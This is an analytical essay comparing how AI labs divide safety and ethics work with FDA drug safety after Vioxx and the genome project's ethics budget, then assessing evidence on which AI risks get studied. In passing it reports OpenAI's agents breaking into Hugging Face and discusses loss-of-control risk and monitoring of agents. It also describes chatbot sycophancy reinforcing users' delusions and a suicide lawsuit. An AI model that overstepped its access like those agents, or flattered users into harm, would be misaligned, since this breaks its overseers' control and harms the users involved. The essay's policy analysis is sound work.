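The painkiller Vioxx made this division a public issue. The FDA approved it in 1999. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found that 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older drug. Vioxx's manufacturer, Merck, suggested that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA couldn't simply order a new warning, so it negotiated the label with Merck until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger.

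David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. He and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Contemporary Pediatrics' *More than we asked for* (2006) recounts how criticism over Vioxx led the FDA to request an outside study from the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health.

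*The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), an Institute of Medicine study that first appeared in September 2006, found that the safety office mostly acted as a consultant to the Office of New Drugs. Its only formal power was to excuse companies from some reporting requirements. The Office of New Drugs often didn't answer the safety office's questions, and safety staff sometimes weren't invited to meetings about their own work. The safety office had gone through eight changes of leadership and four reorganisations in ten years.

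Some of this low standing came from the kind of evidence the safety staff used. Reviewers in the Office of New Drugs were mostly physicians who worked with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Safety staff relied on reports of side effects and on the medical records of ordinary patients, which their colleagues often regarded as "soft". This fits Abbott's theory that professions give more prestige to purer work. Trials are more reliable for showing what a drug causes, but they are often too small or short to reveal rare or slow-developing harms.

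The US Food and Drug Administration's staff working on the safety of drugs already on sale grew from 94 to 132 full-time equivalents after 2004. Those figures leave out safety work elsewhere in the agency, including in the Office of New Drugs, which spent 51% of its scientific and technical effort on safety, according to the Institute of Medicine. As with AI labs, counting staff by team name would miss much of the work.

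The FDA's funding also favoured approving drugs over monitoring them afterwards. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees in return for faster decisions, with targets such as finishing 90% of standard reviews within 12 months. The Institute of Medicine explains that the fees were a response to complaints that patients were waiting too long for new treatments. Until 2002 the FDA could not legally spend any of this money on monitoring drugs after approval. After that it could spend about 5% of the fees on monitoring, and only for newer drugs. The FDA had to report its review times to Congress, but had no similar targets for spotting harm.

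In a 2003 government survey, 18% of reviewers at the FDA's drug centre said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their doubts about it. Medical officers and similar staff were leaving the FDA at about twice the rate of those at two other federal health agencies (10.5% compared with 5.5% and 4.7%). A government report blamed heavy workloads and a lack of training, among other reasons.

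The evidence that faster approval made drugs more dangerous is less clear. Companies later withdrew 4.4% of new drugs from 1985–88, 1.6% from 1993–96 and 5.3% from 1997–2000. But there were only 15 withdrawals in 16 years, too few to establish a trend. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of harm, because a dangerous drug may stay on the market and an early withdrawal can be a sign that monitoring works.

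The committee wanted the safety office to have a member on every team reviewing a new drug (one of its main proposals, according to the trade magazine MM+M). It also wanted the two offices to share authority over safety decisions after approval. The FDA said it was following most of the committee's advice, but Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report* notes that several of the agency's plans differed from what the committee intended.

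In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new safety warnings, require companies to study drugs already on sale and restrict how doctors use risky ones. It also let the agency spend more of the companies' fees on safety and told it to build a system for finding side effects in millions of medical records. These changes addressed the delay over Vioxx's label. But the law gave the new powers to the FDA as a whole and did not make the safety office equal to the Office of New Drugs. The two offices signed an agreement in 2009 that gave the safety staff a larger role.

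It is hard to measure whether patients are safer as a result. A 2017 study found that 71 of the 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. Only three were withdrawn. If the FDA issued more warnings after 2007, that could mean drugs had become more dangerous or the agency had become better at finding problems.

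### The genome project's fixed budget for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that it would spend part of its budget on studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the research. The share rose from about 3% to 5%, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the institutes' part of the project. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3%.

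The Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so a 3% to 5% share for ethics research would be $81 million to $135 million. A fixed share has an advantage over NASA's arrangement because no laboratory director could decide to buy less ethics research in a difficult year. The amount also grew with the project, unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment, which did not grow with the company.

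Most of the money went to university researchers, who studied how people respond to genetic tests, who should have access to the results, and whether employers and insurers might use them to discriminate. This work helped to shape a 1996 law that limited the use of genetic information in group health insurance, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which extended the protection to employment. Patient groups share the credit for these laws, because they campaigned for them for years. The programme also set up a task force that led the government to create an advisory committee on genetic testing.

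Critics joked that the programme existed to keep bioethicists employed. It paid for conferences, training and academic careers, and helped create a profession whose members mostly wrote for one another. A congressional committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no good way to turn its research into policy. Its researchers could not delay the sequencing or change its aims, and they relied on grants from the project they were studying.

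Watson may never have wanted them to have much influence. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group and later resigned, wrote in a 1999 memoir that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk endlessly and get nothing done. This is one person's recollection, and Watson was known for provocative remarks. He had also publicly defended the ethics budget as a way to prevent the misuse of genetics, and Congress probably would not have provided the money without him.

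Ethical concerns changed the Human Genome Project's scientific work at least once. In 1996 its funders issued rules on consent and privacy for people who donated DNA for sequencing, and laboratories had to build new collections of DNA to comply. The rules worked because the funders could withhold money from laboratories that ignored them. Without the funders' backing, a researcher studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) who found the same problem could only have published a paper about it.

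One defence of the programme is that it was never meant to control the science. Most of the risks came from how employers, insurers and doctors might use the results, rather than from reading the genome itself. Research that prepared lawmakers for those uses may have been more useful than a veto over the laboratories. That defence is less convincing for AI, where the developer often controls both the research and the product.

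### How well the comparison fits AI

People remember Challenger, Columbia and Vioxx because they went wrong. Investigators who know about a disaster can easily find that safety staff were weak, but many organisations that never have an accident may have similar weaknesses. The banking research avoids this problem by including banks that did well. Its results are also the least dramatic of the four cases, which is a reason to be wary of drawing strong lessons from the other three.

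AI has fewer settled standards than spaceflight. NASA's engineers could test how a seal behaved in the cold and write a temperature limit. AI researchers have no comparable limit for when a language model is too deceptive to release, and they disagree about what many safety benchmarks measure. An independent technical authority at an AI lab would therefore often have to use its own judgement where NASA's could apply a rule. It could still enforce clear procedures, such as finishing the required tests before a release or monitoring every agent that can reach the internet. Several of the known failures at AI labs have involved such procedures, so the lack of deeper standards is not a good reason to delay setting up an authority.

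AI also differs from banking in how much feedback is available. A bank's share price moves every trading day, which gave Ellul and Yerramilli thousands of observations. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that frontier safety frameworks are designed to prevent, so nobody can check whether labs with stronger safety staff have fewer of them. In this respect, AI is more like the Shuttle. David Robinson's comparison of OpenAI with nuclear power stations is weaker for the same reason, since nuclear operators learned from decades of running their plants. AI companies do have plenty of data on everyday harms, such as biased decisions or bad medical advice, and could monitor their products for these much as the FDA monitors drugs.

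Labs can also learn from near misses. NASA had years of warnings about the O-rings and the foam, but managers grew used to them because the Shuttle kept returning safely. The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a warning of this kind, and the company did slow its work in response. Responding this way will be harder if smaller incidents become routine. NASA's board said the technical authority should decide what counted as an anomaly, so that managers couldn't redefine a warning as normal.

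Safety researchers at frontier labs also have a much stronger position than NASA's safety staff had. Many do frontier research themselves, publish widely and earn as much as some of their colleagues in capabilities. They are less likely to lose an argument to colleagues who understand the technology better. AI ethics staff are often more like the FDA's safety office, since they work as consultants and use evidence about people that technical colleagues may consider less rigorous.

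But doing frontier research creates a conflict that NASA's inspectors mostly didn't have. Someone who helped design a model's safety training may be reluctant to report that it failed. The official at Johnson who had to review his own work was in a similar position. A lab can reduce the problem by having one group build the safeguards and another judge them. The judges would need their own computing power, because a team that has to ask a research executive for it is much like a NASA safety office that had to sell its services. A fixed share of the computing budget would help, but the genome project's ethicists had a fixed share of its budget and still couldn't stop anything, so the judges would also need sign-off rights that executives can't override.

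The greatest difference may be in outside regulation. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, however weak the company's own safety staff are. No American regulator has that power over frontier AI models, so a lab's staff must do work that drug companies share with the government. The FDA's history suggests that creating such a regulator would not end the conflict between speed and safety, which could reappear among the regulator's own staff depending on how lawmakers funded it and what targets they set.

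## Whether the division decides which risks are taken seriously

The division of AI research probably affects which risks researchers study. Its effect on governments and companies is much less certain, because politics, lawsuits and publicity explain many of their decisions at least as well.

The argument that the division matters has three premises:

1. The people who study a risk produce most of the evidence for it.
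2. Evidence from larger or higher-status groups gets more attention.
3. A group's size and status don't match the size of the risk it studies.

If all three are true, governments and companies will probably neglect some serious risks. Suppose two risks are equally serious, but 90 researchers study the first and 10 study the second. Each researcher publishes one finding a year, and officials are twice as likely to read a finding from the larger, better-known group. They will read 18 findings about the first risk for every one about the second, and may conclude that the first is far more dangerous.

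### Which risks researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked for risks that leading institutions were missing. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, a broad category that included bias.

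Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave the universities 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people are using a product.

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Financial uses | 36 | 9 |
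| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These areas made up 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

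The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI research, including capabilities work, so they make the gap in safety research look larger than it is. The keyword search could also miss relevant papers. It looked for "addictive" and "persuasive", for example, but a paper about "emotional dependence" might contain neither word. Like Finke's figures for three frontier labs, the counts leave out research that companies don't publish.

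The journal version that Strauss and colleagues published in 2026 used the same papers, so it adds no more recent evidence. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2022 and 2025. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety in a broad sense, but only ten concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. These threats also received little attention in technical documents from seven American and Chinese developers.

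The two studies differ on misinformation. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that "information hazards" were among the most studied risks, probably because they included all work on factual accuracy, while Strauss and colleagues counted false statements separately. The gap in research on addiction is better established, since both studies found it.

However, evidence for a risk can come from outside AI research. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite studies of deskilling and addiction from medicine, business and education. In one, doctors who had regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at the procedure. In another, researchers followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found more loneliness and emotional dependence among those who used it most, although lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

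Lawsuits and news reports also produce evidence. Strauss and colleagues point to families who sued Character.ai, which offers chatbot companions, over self-harm among teenagers. The first premise is therefore too strong. When few researchers study a risk, evidence still appears, but much of it comes after people have been hurt.

### Whose evidence gets attention

Citation counts support the second premise, at least within research. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. After they adjusted for topic, company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. This fits Merton's theory that recognition follows reputation. But company researchers also have better access to the most capable models, so their papers may be more useful.

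Governments don't set priorities by counting citations, and a field's size seems to matter less to them. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, but the institutes that governments began creating in 2023 were for safety. The support of eminent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio may explain this. Governments' long-standing interest in weapons and cyberattacks may also explain it, since it would have made safety research useful to them whatever its status.

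### Whether research effort matches the size of the risk

Testing the third premise requires a measure of risk that doesn't depend on how many people study it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues come closest to providing one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds in which people see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that, within five years, each risk would cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

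The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations took no new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, so the shortage of papers about it might be reasonable, but it came eighth when each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most.

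These rankings are uncertain. The five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. More fundamentally, experts judged severity only for risks within their own expertise. If specialists tend to overrate the danger they study, the ratings will reflect how research is divided. A risk that nobody specialises in would also be hard to rate.

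News reports emphasize different risks. *RiskNet* (2026) classifies AI incidents reported in the news. Unreliable systems account for 19.8% of them, cyberattacks and weapons for 18.2%, fraud for 11.8% and false information for 11.1%. Neither the concentration of power nor excessive reliance is among the six most common types. But journalists mostly report events, and there is no obvious day to report a slow change such as growing dependence on chatbots.

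The third premise is plausible, since researchers choose subjects partly for the funding, data and jobs available. But without an independent measure of risk, nobody can say which subjects have too few researchers or by how much.

A large research community also does not guarantee that companies will act on the dangers it studies, even when they employ some of the researchers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported on grades that outside reviewers had given nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. The companies did worst on existential safety, the prevention of disasters that could end or permanently cripple humanity, although this is a central concern of safety research. The institute campaigns about such risks and may set a demanding standard.

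### The distraction claim and its reverse

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As Roytburg and Miller describe the argument, talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with a speculative danger.

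*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls stories about existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges loss-of-control scenarios to be weakly plausible and warns that regulators who overestimate them may neglect more immediate and measurable harms.

The same reasoning supports the reverse claim. If regulators underestimate loss of control, work on bias or misinformation could leave them unprepared for a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Roytburg and Miller also describe a "scoping argument" against ethics research, which is that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for engineers to put into practice. Someone who accepts this argument may think money for ethics would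 do more good elsewhere. But some ethics research, such as work on fairness measures, is already precise.

Both claims depend on the assumption that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions that assumption for the distraction claim. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. According to the paper, the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment in AI wouldn't necessarily reduce efforts to address present harms.

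### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen and how large the impact would be.

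The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
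| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only result that supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the third experiment. The third experiment was also more precise, because everyone in it rated every statement, while people in the second rated only one statement of each type. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

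The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm, since they could rate both ten out of ten.

### Why concern differs from money, staff and law

When a budget is fixed, spending more on one risk means spending less on another. Suppose a foundation divides $10 million equally between research on bias and research on loss of control. After a year of headlines about extinction, it gives $2 million to bias and $8 million to loss of control. Research on bias has lost 60% of its money, even if the public is as concerned about bias as before. But if the headlines also attracted new donors and the total rose to $25 million, the same 20% share would give bias research $5 million, as much as it had originally.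 Whether talk of extinction reduces funding for ethics research therefore depends on how much it increases total funding, which surveys of public opinion cannot measure.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Experienced researchers are even harder to add quickly than money, so hiring in one field may leave another with fewer of them for several years.

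Laws can cover both kinds of risk. The European Union's AI Act regulates uses such as hiring, where discrimination is a major concern, as well as severe risks from the most capable models. But the officials who enforce it have limited time, so the conflict over priorities may return after a law passes.

Public concern doesn't reliably determine what governments do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If governments followed public concern, their AI institutes would probably give these subjects priority. Publicity can still influence politicians. Jacob Coxon's widely read warning when he left Anthropic led a senator to promise a bill, though the bill may never become law.

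### What international reports cover

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, covers concerns from both fields. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It treats scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent as harms with clear evidence. The evidence for large job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control is growing but less certain.

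*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) made a similar distinction in November. It found many incidents of criminal misuse, while the evidence on catastrophic risks came mainly from model tests and expert judgement. These reports count against the idea that concern about catastrophe has pushed present harms off the international agenda. But including a risk in a report takes little effort, so the reports are weak evidence of where governments will put money and staff.

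### The renamed institutes in Britain and the United States

When Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its stated goal was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and wouldn't focus on bias. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse.

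Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave Parliament two explanations. In a statement published by UK Parliament, he said the new name better reflected what the team had always prioritised. In a letter ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination.

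Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had excluded (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). A challenge fund can support useful projects, but it doesn't replace a permanent team that tests the most capable models for bias.

The new remit favoured crime and national security, including some harms that ethics researchers study. Fraud and child sexual abuse are happening now, so the change didn't simply put speculative risks ahead of present ones. Kyle also told Parliament that the government couldn't ignore risks from the models themselves.

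The American institute changed more sharply. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). The centre would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift in national priorities from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competition.

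The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' version of the story, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

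Politics explains these changes better than staffing does. Ministers announced the new priorities on particular days, whereas remits that depended on the number of safety and ethics researchers should have changed gradually as those numbers changed. The American change came less than five months after Donald Trump returned to office. Britain's government renamed its institute seven months after taking power, in the same week that it refused to sign an international pact on inclusive and ethical AI, as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reports.

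Staffing may still have made the British change easier. If Kyle was right that the team had never concentrated on bias, few people inside the institute had a reason to resist it. The new remit will also affect staffing, since the criminal misuse team will need specialists in crime and security. In this case the government's priorities shaped the workforce, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the division decided which risks are taken seriously.

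### A risk between the fields: users' mental health

Some risks belong only partly to each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that safety and ethics researchers can overlook problems when they divide up the work without discussing how their subjects interact. The concentration of power may be one example. Their classification puts coups carried out with AI under safety, and technologies that benefit some groups at others' expense under ethics.

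Harm to chatbot users' mental health can involve both ethics and safety risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance as an ethics risk and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as a safety risk. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his family is spying on him. The chatbot agrees, and he spends more time with it and less with his family. A safety researcher might measure how often the model agrees with false beliefs, while an ethics researcher might study how users become isolated. Neither study would show whether less agreement leads to less isolation. Because safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, a study that tests this link may take longer to appear.

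The division could therefore help explain why Chalkidis and Søgaard found so few papers on the subject, but it can't explain everything that followed. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In October, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that chatbots have been involved in suicides and have sometimes supported users' harmful beliefs. Lawmakers and at least one company acted while AI conferences still had little research on the subject, and safety researchers gave it more attention after the harm became public.

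Several other explanations could account for both the early neglect and the later action.

Researchers may have avoided the subject because they thought other dangers were worse. In that case, the field's small size would result from their beliefs rather than cause the neglect. The study of bank risk officers also had difficulty separating cause from effect. Experts in the Delphi study gave excessive reliance a low severity rating, which fits this explanation, but they placed it much higher among their personal concerns, which doesn't.

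The convictions of lab leaders could explain why frontier safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. The heads of the leading labs signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Strauss and colleagues partly blame existential-risk philosophy for the companies' research priorities. This explanation is less convincing for the thousands of conference papers by people who don't work for these leaders. Strauss and colleagues argue that the philosophy spread to universities too, but they don't test whether it changed what academics studied.

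**Legal liability and profit.** Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies give priority to risks the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content. OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the lawsuit, which fits this explanation. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage research, because a company that finds its chatbot makes users dependent has produced evidence for the users' lawyers. A company also loses business if its chatbot insults people, but may gain business if they become dependent on it.

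Journalists reported the lawsuit widely, so its legal and public effects are almost impossible to separate. Comparing it with a lawsuit that got little coverage, or with a well-publicised harm that led to no lawsuit, would help separate them. Press coverage may also influence which part of the problem gets attention, because journalists report a teenager's death but usually not a slight increase in loneliness among a million people.

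Some risks are easier to measure than others. A researcher can send a model 1,000 requests for bomb-making instructions and count the refusals the same day, but measuring dependence on a chatbot means following people for months. If 2% of people became seriously dependent without a new chatbot feature and 3% did with it, a study would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This difficulty helps explain why academics who need to publish regularly choose other subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard make a similar argument, though they say their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception.

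Companies can measure these harms much more easily because they have records of millions of conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people. No outside researcher could have produced this estimate, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the users' distress. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to such data while protecting users' privacy. Universities could then study these harms without waiting for a lawsuit or for a company to publish its own figures.
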